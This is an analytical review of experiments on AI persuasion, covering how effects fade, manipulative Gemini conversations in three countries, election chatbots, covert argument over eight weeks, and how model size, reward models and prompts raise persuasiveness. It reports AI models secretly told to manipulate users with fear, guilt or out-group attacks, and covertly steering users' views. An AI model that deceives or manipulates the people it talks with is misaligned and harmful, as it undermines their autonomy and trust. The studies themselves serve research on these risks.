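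| Time since the conversation | 40% survives each month | 82% survives each month | 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| half a month | 63% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 month | 40% | 82% | 40% |
| 2 months | 16% | 67% | 22% |
| 5 months | 1% | 37% | 14% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |

The last two columns agree at ten months and differ most in the first few months. A follow-up one or two months after the newer conversations could have distinguished between them, but the September 2026 survey came too late for that. It reached people after a median of ten months in the two experiments with laypeople and debaters, and five months in the one with canvassers. With a constant 18% loss, the AI's effect after five months would still have been about 4.8 points, compared with 1.8 if the decay had levelled off. The pooled figure of 1.9 can't be used to distinguish between these two possibilities because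 it combines both delays.

Research procedures could also make effects fade faster than they would outside a study. In *Levers*, participants received a debrief after their second rating, but a political campaign would have no reason to provide one. If a debrief makes people discount what the AI told them, it lowers the follow-up effect but not the immediate one.

### How delay changes comparisons

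Delay can shrink the difference between two persuaders even if both keep the same share of their effect. If the AI's immediate effect is $A$ and the humans' is $H$, the AI's lead at follow-up is

$$\text{lead}_t = R_A A - R_H H$$

The AI's initial effect was 12.9 points and the humans' was 7.3, a lead of 5.6 points. If both had kept 14% of their effect, the lead would have fallen to 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a later lead of 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), apparently because the AI kept a larger share of its effect than the humans did. The AI therefore lost nearly three quarters of its lead in points, although its effect became a larger multiple of the humans' effect. The later multiple, 1.9 divided by 0.4, is almost meaningless because the humans' true effect could be zero.

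The lead is statistically significant even though the intervals around the two effects overlap. Both effects use the same control group, so an error in that group's average shifts both by the same amount and cancels out of the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. Its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of counterarguments, and attitudes adopted without much thought tend not to last as long. Their estimates show no sign of faster fading but don't rule it out. If the AI had kept 20% of its effect and the humans 24%, the later effects would have been about 2.6 and 1.8 points, and the AI's lead would have been 0.8 points, all within the published intervals.

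An experiment in education did find that the AI's effect faded faster. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares a personalised AI dialogue about misconceptions with a textbook treatment and a neutral control. The dialogue corrected more at first, but two months later its effect had fallen towards the textbook's, which was smaller and fairly stable. Both groups still did better than the control group. The paper considers whether the tutor's explanations were easy to accept without deeper thought, or whether the convergence was the ordinary fading of any single lesson. Fading at an equal rate would have shrunk the textbook's effect too, so its stability favours the first explanation, or some other difference in how long the effects of the two kinds of lesson last.

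The persuader with the larger initial effect could have the smaller effect later. For example, a 12-point effect that retains 20% of its size falls to 2.4 points, while an 8-point effect that retains 40% falls to 3.2. None of these follow-ups found such a reversal. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video were about equally persuasive at both times, retaining 57% and 56% of their initial effects.

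### Persistence and the wish to please

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that politeness towards the researchers can hardly explain the 1.9 points that remained months later, though a few participants may have remembered the study and tried to be consistent. The 11 points that faded could have been politeness or real persuasion, since real persuasion fades too. If people are equally polite after talking with an AI and with a human, politeness doesn't affect the AI's lead over human persuaders. That lead fell by 4.1 points, so at least that much of the fading must be a loss of real opinion change, or of real differences between the persuaders' effects. This argument fails if people also give more polite answers after talking with a more impressive partner.

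A better test would be to ask some participants for their opinion a day later, in a survey with no visible link to the first. Politeness towards the original researchers should disappear with that link, whereas forgetting takes time. A large drop in the measured effect within a day would suggest that many of the first answers were given out of politeness, and a small drop that most people had changed their minds.

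### Why one follow-up date is not enough

Even if every study measured its effects after the same delay, say ten months, effects with the same share left could have faded very differently. In the table above, two patterns of decay both end at 14%. With an initial effect of 12.9 points, the average effect over the ten months would be about 5.6 points if it shrank by a constant proportion each month, and 2.7 if it faded rapidly and then leveled off. The difference matters if people vote, donate or talk to their friends in the meantime.

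Measuring later also requires a much larger sample. Estimating an effect that has shrunk to 14% of its original size with the same relative precision takes about 51 times as many people, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. First ratings also become less useful for reducing noise over time. If the correlation between first and later ratings drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the unexplained variance rises from 36% to 64%, and the multiple grows from 51 to about 90. Measuring early requires fewer people but can't show whether the effect lasts.

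Measuring the effect at several dates is more informative, but repeatedly asking the same people may remind them of the conversation and prolong its effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to one follow-up, perhaps after a week, a month or six months. Each participant then gives an immediate rating and one later rating, so the retention ratio for each date compares the same people at both times. The relevant date depends on the decision. For a chatbot that talks with voters in the last week before an election, the effect a few days later matters more than the effect after ten months. But none of these studies followed up on political opinion less than a month after the conversation.

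## The participants, the country and the setting

A persuasion experiment may not generalise for three reasons. The participants may be unlike the rest of their country, the country may be unlike others, or the conversation may be one that people would never have had without payment. Researchers can reweight a panel that contains too many graduates, but they have to repeat the experiment elsewhere to learn whether the result holds in other countries. Neither remedy solves the third problem. If researchers pay a representative sample of British adults to chat about rail fares, they still can't tell how many of them would otherwise have discussed the subject with a chatbot.

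Most of these experiments recruit from online panels. Tadepalli suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly, which would make the measured effects too large. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis of their second experiment using only people who had opposed the AI's position beforehand, the results were similar. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* also reports that conversations before an election moved even strong partisans. All these people had joined a panel, though, and equally strong partisans who would never join one may be harder to move.

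### One model in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 crowd workers, one study for each combination of three countries and three kinds of decision. The UK had 3,590 participants, the US had 3,749 and India had 2,762. In the policy studies, participants considered a national policy, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they compared two invented food supplements.

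About a third of the participants read cards slanted towards one option. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one option. For half of the chat group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

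Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started neutral or on the promoted side had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who started on the other side had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone could then take two actions, one of which involved money.

| Decision | Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratios against cards |
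|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Policy | flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Policy | signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 and 1.34 |
| Policy | donated from a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Finance | strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| Finance | flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
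| Finance | asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 and 1.20 |
| Finance | invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| Health | strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
| Health | flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Health | asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Health | paid for a trial from a bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

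The manipulative version of Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in the health studies and 49% in the finance studies. By odds ratio, however, it was very persuasive about investments and hardly persuasive about health, because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, compared with 58% for the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. The model probably did worse on health too, since its average helpfulness rating without the instruction to manipulate was 2.7 out of 5 in the health studies and 4.3 in the policy studies.

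Investing was the only financial action that rose significantly. Participants could put an extra bonus into the strategy they had just chosen, believing that the money could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, each £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so investing was attractive even without persuasion. Donating to a civic organisation or paying for a supplement trial meant giving up part of the bonus. The organisation, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end. With the two AI groups combined, donations rose from 12.1% to 14.6% (a difference of 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 4.9). This is weak evidence of a small effect, which the separate comparisons were too imprecise to detect.

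The increase in petition signing is partly due to the AI changing more minds than the cards did. Each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and only signatures for the promoted side counted, so more people in the AI group could give a signature that counted. Assuming nobody left the promoted side, about 77% of people were on it after talking with the manipulative AI and 69% after reading cards. If both groups were equally willing to sign, this gap alone would have raised signing by about 4 of the observed 7 points.

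The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on all four outcomes in all three kinds of decision. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in fewer than half of theirs. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take both kinds of action. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

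But these tests combined all three groups in each country, including the people who only read cards. Suppose half of Indian participants sign a petition whether they read cards or talk with the AI, while in the UK 30% sign after cards and 40% after the AI. With two thirds of people in the AI groups, the overall rates are 50% in India and 37% in the UK. India has the higher rate although the AI had no effect there. A test of whether the AI is more persuasive in one country has to compare the effects:

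$$(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{cards}})_{\text{India}} - (p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{cards}})_{\text{UK}}$$

With samples of this size, the margin of error for petition signing would be about ±8 points, more than the AI's average effect of 6 points. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between India and the other two countries. The nine studies therefore show that the whole procedure produced different results in India, but not whether Gemini was more or less persuasive there.

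### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues also had another language model check every Gemini response in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency, pressure to conform and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Even so, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups.

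The instruction to manipulate made participants more likely to strengthen their beliefs about finance and health, and more likely to reverse their beliefs about health. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these effects. The instructions also differed in that only one version of the model was told to avoid deception.

In the policy conversations, participants moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an out-group. These correlations may not be causal. If the model appeals to guilt when someone is resisting, guilt will appear to backfire even if it helps a little. Mislabelled responses could also hide a real link. The model used to label the responses correctly labelled 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult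 ones.

### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voters in three countries in a 2025 *Nature* article. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election, the April 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. Polskie Radio reports more than 1,500 Canadian participants.

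In the US, the AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points, which is 2.6 times the larger American effect and 6.6 times the smaller one. The larger American effect was also 2.6 times the smaller one, so the difference between candidates within the US was proportionally about as large as the smaller difference between countries.

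The effect may have been smaller in the United States because American voters already knew more about the candidates. Trump had been a national political figure for nearly a decade, whereas Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberal Party for less than two months. Polskie Radio reports that the Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts and figures. That fits this explanation, because facts should persuade people most when they are new. Researchers could test it further by checking whether Canadians moved more when the AI discussed Carney than when it discussed his better-known opponent, Pierre Poilievre.

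American voters may also be more polarised than Canadian voters. PsyPost reported that strong partisans changed their views, so polarisation doesn't prevent persuasion, though it could still make persuasion less effective. If polarisation explains why the effect was smaller in the US than in Canada, weak partisans in the US should have changed their views about as much as Canadians did.

A further experiment in Massachusetts is evidence against the possibility that the American participants were harder to persuade, perhaps because of how the researchers recruited them. Vargiu and Nai report effects of more than 10 points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans therefore moved at least as far as Canadians and Poles when the question was less familiar and less tied to a party. Familiarity and polarisation could each explain this result, and the comparison can't separate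 them.

Timing is a less likely explanation for the larger effect in Canada. The Canadian experiment took place in the last week of the campaign, when voters had probably heard more about the candidates than the Americans had, and that should have made the effect smaller. But the comparison includes only one national election per country, so any feature of either election could explain the difference, and a second Canadian election might produce a result closer to the American one.

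### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and they had agreed to talk with it. The eight-week field experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski came closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

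The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Assuming equal group sizes and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last ratings, the margin of error was about ±0.05. On those assumptions, the true covert effect could have been zero and was probably less than a quarter of the open one.

The two treatments differed in at least three ways. Everyone in the open group discussed the policy, while people in the covert group discussed it only if they brought it up. The AI's aim was obvious to the open group but hidden from the covert group. The open conversation came at the end, whereas the covert arguments could have come weeks before the final measurement, so their effects may have faded.

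The size of the first difference depends on how often the policy came up, and the abstract gives no count. Let $s$ be the share of people who heard the covert arguments and $e$ the average effect on them. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, then:

$$0.034 = s \times e$$

The table shows $e$ for different shares. The last column allows for fading. It assumes that each person heard the arguments once, at a random time during the eight weeks, and that 40% of the effect survived each month, as in *Levers*. On average, about 48% of the effect would then have remained at the end.

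| Share who heard the arguments | Effect on them at the end (standard deviations) | Effect on them at first, allowing for fading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

If the policy came up with only a fifth of participants, the covert arguments could have been as persuasive at first as the open conversation. If it came up with everyone, the covert arguments were at most about a fifth as persuasive, and less if people heard them repeatedly. Researchers could use conversation logs to distinguish between these cases, but counting mentions would not be enough, because a sentence about tariffs in reply to a question about grocery prices exposes someone to much less persuasion than a whole conversation about tariffs.

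Secrecy is unlikely to explain the small effect by itself. In the experiment Nonalgorithmic describes, advisers with a hidden aim changed many people's choices, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. Akbulut and colleagues' studies also hid Gemini's goal, and the petition experiments hid the model's aim. In all of these, the conversation was certain to be about the decision the researchers measured. People may also have had weaker opinions about a fitness tracker or an invented fund than about an economic policy, so secrecy could matter more in politics.

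A fourth group could help separate these explanations. Its members would discuss the policy at the end of the eight weeks with a chatbot whose aim was hidden. Comparing them with the openly persuaded group would isolate the effect of secrecy, and comparing them with the original covert group would show the combined effect of exposure and timing.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. For a chatbot like this one, 0.034 is the more relevant estimate because it includes everyone who never mentioned the policy. It could be too low for a subject that people ask about every day, or for a chatbot that raises the subject unprompted.

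### Exposure times effect

Chen and colleagues build exposure into their estimate of risk. They use the political scientist John Zaller's theory that a message changes a voter's mind only if the voter first receives it and then accepts it. Most experiments on language models measure only acceptance, because everyone in the treatment group receives the message. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) make the related criticism that research under "enforced exposure" neglects whether people consider AI outreach legitimate, which could affect whether they reply at all.

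If a share $r$ of the targeted people receive the message, and it has an average effect of $\tau_r$ on those people, the average effect on everyone targeted is

$$r \times \tau_r$$

If a campaign's chatbot texted 100,000 voters and 1.7% replied, as in a 2026 campaign Tadepalli cites, it would get 1,700 replies. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, though the effect partly faded over the next five weeks. At that rate, the chatbot would gain about 221 supporters, or 0.22% of the voters it contacted. An advertisement that reached 60,000 of the same voters and persuaded 0.5% of them would gain 300.

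This calculation assumes that the people who reply are as persuadable as the participants in the experiment. If most of those who reply already support the campaign, the conversation might persuade only 5% of them, or 85 people. The calculation should use the effect on people who would choose to have the conversation, which an experiment with paid participants doesn't measure.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting voters' attention. With a 13-point effect, the language model cost is about $6 to $10 for each person who has the conversation. They still concluded that the chatbots of the time were not a substantial threat, because traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

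That conclusion rested partly on evidence that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign material. In their second experiment, 5,267 people watched a real advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, chatted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or received a placebo, and the advertisements did at least as well as the chatbot. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The newer result raises the effect, $\tau_r$, but doesn't change the reply rate, $r$. In the example, doubling the effect to 26 points would gain 442 supporters, as would doubling the reply rate to 3.4%.

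Exposure also depends on who controls the chatbot. A campaign has to persuade strangers to start a conversation, while the developer of a popular chatbot already has an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five of its rivals had 121 million daily users in March 2025. For a developer, exposure would be limited by how often users raise the subject, as in the eight-week experiment.

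### Persuasion outside paid studies

A dispute about how much AI persuasion matters in practice centres on the importance of exposure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and researchers avoid that problem in experiments by paying people to talk with a chatbot.

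Tadepalli argues that success in studies has not carried over to the real world. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

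*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the first version of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' paper on debaters and canvassers (2026), presents its result as evidence of a capability. In a passage that Import AI (2026) quotes, it leaves open how, where and for whom people will use that capability. Vargiu and Nai also say that effects in real political environments are unclear, because people can ignore a chatbot and hear competing messages. They still consider the experiments compelling evidence that AI has at least the potential to shape political attitudes.

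The midterms are weak evidence against that capability. An AI-generated advertisement is a static message, so it says little about conversations, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Conversations could have worked exactly as well as in the experiments without producing a visible swing. If chatbots had texted a fifth of all voters, with a 1.7% reply rate and a 13-point effect, support would have risen by

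$$0.20 \times 0.017 \times 13 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

Nobody could detect that when polls are off by four points. The influence operations are also an incomplete test, since OpenAI can report only the ones it finds. The first report also covered models much older than those that beat the debaters. The operations support Simon's point about attention, because those without an audience had almost nobody to persuade.

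The same evidence is more informative about total impact. A large swing towards the side that used more AI would have been easy to notice, and there was none in the midterms. AI persuasion therefore probably had little overall influence on those elections, whatever the effect of each conversation.

Tadepalli also claims that each conversation is less persuasive outside a study, because paid participants are more attentive and trust the AI more. To test this directly, researchers could text voters an unpaid invitation to chat, then randomly assign those who reply to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. If the effect is 13 points, about 230 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting them at a 1.7% reply rate would take about 27,000 text messages, plus more to allow for people who don't answer the final survey. Comparing everyone who received a persuasive chatbot's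 invitation with everyone who didn't would require about 800,000 people in each group, because the low reply rate would dilute the effect to 0.22 points.

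## The model: size, training, prompt and message length

Experiments also differ in which language model does the persuading. People often claim that larger models are more persuasive, which would mean that AI persuasion improves whenever developers spend more on training. This is hard to test because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in training data, reply length and post-training (the training after pre-training that shapes how a model converses and follows instructions), as well as in size.

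### Single messages from small and large models

In April 2024 Anthropic compared the persuasiveness of five of its models in an experiment with 3,832 participants. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims were about subjects on which few people have settled views, such as AI companions. Anthropic divided the models into compact ones (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and larger frontier ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Within each class, every new generation was more persuasive than the last, which Anthropic described as a scaling trend.

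Comparing generations within one class doesn't test the effect of size. Anthropic gave no model sizes, and Claude 3 Opus could have beaten Claude 2 because of better data or post-training. Opus and Haiku make a better test because they belong to the same generation. Opus was more persuasive than Haiku, but this is only one pair. The scores also measure changes in ratings from before to after reading, with no control group for the same claims. Any drift between the ratings would raise all five scores by a similar amount, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

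In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used the same 10,000 examples to train all 22 to follow instructions. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are undisclosed, so the researchers assumed that each had 300 billion parameters. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten political issues. Participants read one message or none and then rated their agreement.

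A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which works out as

$$1.26 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.9 \text{ points per doubling}, \qquad 1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.9 \text{ points per tenfold increase}$$

Increasing model size has diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 10 to 100 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

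The largest models were less persuasive than even this line predicts. It predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters will beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, but neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several curves and found that one that levels off fit best. That curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which keeps rising, predicts a difference of perhaps 5 points, and the logarithmic line above predicts 5.8. When each curve was used to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, the average errors were 1.40 for the levelling curve,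 1.47 for the logarithmic line and 1.51 for the power law, so the data favour levelling off only slightly.

The slope also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. On roughly one issue in fourteen, a larger model would be expected to persuade no better than a small one.

Larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they more reliably wrote coherent messages on the assigned topic and side. The researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, being on the right topic and arguing for the right side. Models averaging 2 or less were not persuasive at all. Once the analysis took this score into account, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. If a coherent message moves people by 7 points and an incoherent one by nothing, a model that writes coherent messages half the time will average 3.5 points, and a larger model that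 always does so will average 7 without arguing any better. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive in this way.

The preprint concluded that completing the task appeared to account for the larger models' advantage and that a ceiling was imminent. The published paper says only that task completion may explain the advantage and that a ceiling may come soon. This caution is justified because nobody randomly assigned the task-completion scores, and a model that stays on topic is probably better in other, unmeasured ways. A 200-word message also gives a more capable model no chance to answer objections, so the result might not hold for conversations.

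### Conversations and effective compute

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *Levers* with 17 models. They measured size by effective compute, the estimated number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. For the open models, this is

$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{pre-training tokens}$$

where a token is a short piece of text. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, used about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations and the largest, Grok-3, an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$.

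The researchers then ran a meta-regression, a regression in which each data point is an estimated effect instead of a person. First they estimated each model's average treatment effect against the control group. They then fitted a line through those effects:

$$\hat\tau_j = a_{s(j)} + \beta \log_{10} C_j + \text{error}_j$$

Here $\hat\tau_j$ is the effect of model $j$, and $\beta$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The term $a_{s(j)}$ gives each of the three studies its own baseline, so a study with more persuadable participants or easier issues doesn't distort the slope. The method also gives less weight to noisy estimates. A more flexible curve did not predict significantly better than a straight line, but a gradual levelling off would be hard to detect with so few models.

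| Models | Post-training | Gain per tenfold compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | mixed | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| open models | the same 100,000 conversations | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| developers' own versions | different and mostly undisclosed | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Participants were randomly assigned to models, but nobody randomly assigned sizes to models. If post-training differs too, the slope combines two things:

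$$\text{observed slope} \approx \beta + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference that post-training makes, on average, between a model and one with ten times its compute. If developers of larger models also do more to make them argue well, $\delta$ is positive and size gets credit for it. If they train their largest models to be brief or even-handed, $\delta$ is negative and the benefit of size is hidden. Giving every open model the same post-training makes $\delta$ roughly zero, so 1.83 is the best estimate of the effect of size. It is still not a pure one. The open models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, with different pre-training data, and a large model may learn more than a small one from the same 100,000 conversations.

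The interval around the 0.32 for developers' own versions includes both zero and 1.59, so the estimate doesn't show that size stops mattering. These models also cover a narrower range of compute, and several of their sizes were estimated by outsiders, which tends to flatten a slope because the estimates contain errors. The difference from the open models was still significant (−1.41 points, with an interval from −2.76 to −0.13). The largest models' post-training may have been less effective at making them persuasive, or the gains from size may level off at the top, as they did in the experiment with single messages. Separating these explanations would require giving a model as large as GPT-4.5 the same post-training as the open models, which only its developer can do.

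The two scaling experiments agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. The earlier one found a gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If all its models were trained on the same amount of text, the gain would also be 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If training text grew in proportion to parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters would require a hundredfold increase in compute, so the gain would be 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute. *Levers* found 1.83, which is between these two figures. The earlier paper emphasises that returns diminish and *Levers* that they are reliable, but both descriptions are consistent with a logarithmic relationship.

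### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that are thought to be the same size but had different post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Its effect (11.8 points) was also greater than those of two models thought to be much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1).

On the line for all models, a gain of 3.50 points would take

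$$10^{3.50/1.59} \approx 160$$

times as much compute. This number is only illustrative. With the ends of the slope's interval in place of 1.59, the answer is anything from 44 to about 1,900. With the slope for developers' own versions, it is 87 billion, which mostly shows how unstable the calculation becomes when the slope is close to zero. A 160-fold increase over GPT-4o would also be about 13 times the estimated compute of Grok-3, the largest model in the data, and the line may bend before then.

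Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from size. They base this on one large difference between two GPT-4o releases, which they compare with the average gain from increasing size. Another update might have made no difference, or made the model less persuasive. Developers have also made large jumps in size. By the estimates in *Levers*, Grok-3 used 180 times as much compute as GPT-3.5. The trend line predicts a gain of 3.6 points from that increase, about the same as the gap between the GPT-4o releases. The result does show that a model can become much more persuasive without getting larger, so a new model's size is a poor guide to its persuasiveness.

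In a pilot for the 24-model experiment, four versions of Llama-2-7B with different post-training, including the developer's own, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. This seems to contradict the point above, but the pilot had only 2,325 participants. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for a difference between two versions would be about ±3 points at best, so the pilot could easily have missed a large effect.

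### Training, prompting and personalizing for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also deliberately tried to make models more persuasive. The GPT-4o update was not meant to do this, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
| newer GPT-4o instead of older | 3.50 |
| reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 |
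| fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 |
| personalization | 0.43 |

A reward model scores another model's output. The researchers made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last study), and the participant saw the one with the best predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which is thought to have used about 50 times as much compute. A small group with modest computing power could therefore build a model as persuasive as a leading model of 2024, outside any developer's control.

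The gain from choosing the best reply depends on how much the replies differ in persuasiveness. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Generating more replies therefore helps little, while a model whose replies vary half as much gets half the benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own models gained less because their replies were more alike.

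Fine-tuning the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. Some of those conversations probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and imitating them would teach the model little.

The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. When the prompt instead told it to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 points to 10.6. The basic prompt did better than prompts based on moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Part of a model's measured effect may therefore be due to its prompt.

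Personalization had a small effect whether researchers put the participant's opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on personal data, or gave that data to the reward model. No method gained more than 1 point in any study. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 messages tailored to individual readers were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*), and customised messages were not clearly better than generic ones (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). A gain of 0.43 points is too small for most experiments to detect, so the three results are compatible. In a conversation, even an unpersonalized model gets information about the participant from what they type, so adding personal data may help less.

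### Claim density

The information prompt led models to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts for a sample of messages correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

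Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so this pattern can't be due to receptive participants drawing more facts out of the model. But a prompt changes more than the number of claims. The information prompt may also make a model sound more expert, which could be what persuades people.

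The slope gives a rough estimate of how much of a difference in persuasion the number of claims explains. The most persuasive combinations in *Levers* made 22.1 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6. At that slope, the extra 16.5 claims would add about 5 points of persuasion, which is most of the actual 6.5-point difference. The reward model added only 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which would add 0.35 points, or 15% of the observed 2.32-point gain. It must mostly have been selecting something else, such as better-chosen claims or a more suitable tone.

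Claims also tended to be less accurate when there were more of them. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the petition experiments, fact-heavy conversations no longer had an advantage when the outcome was whether people signed.

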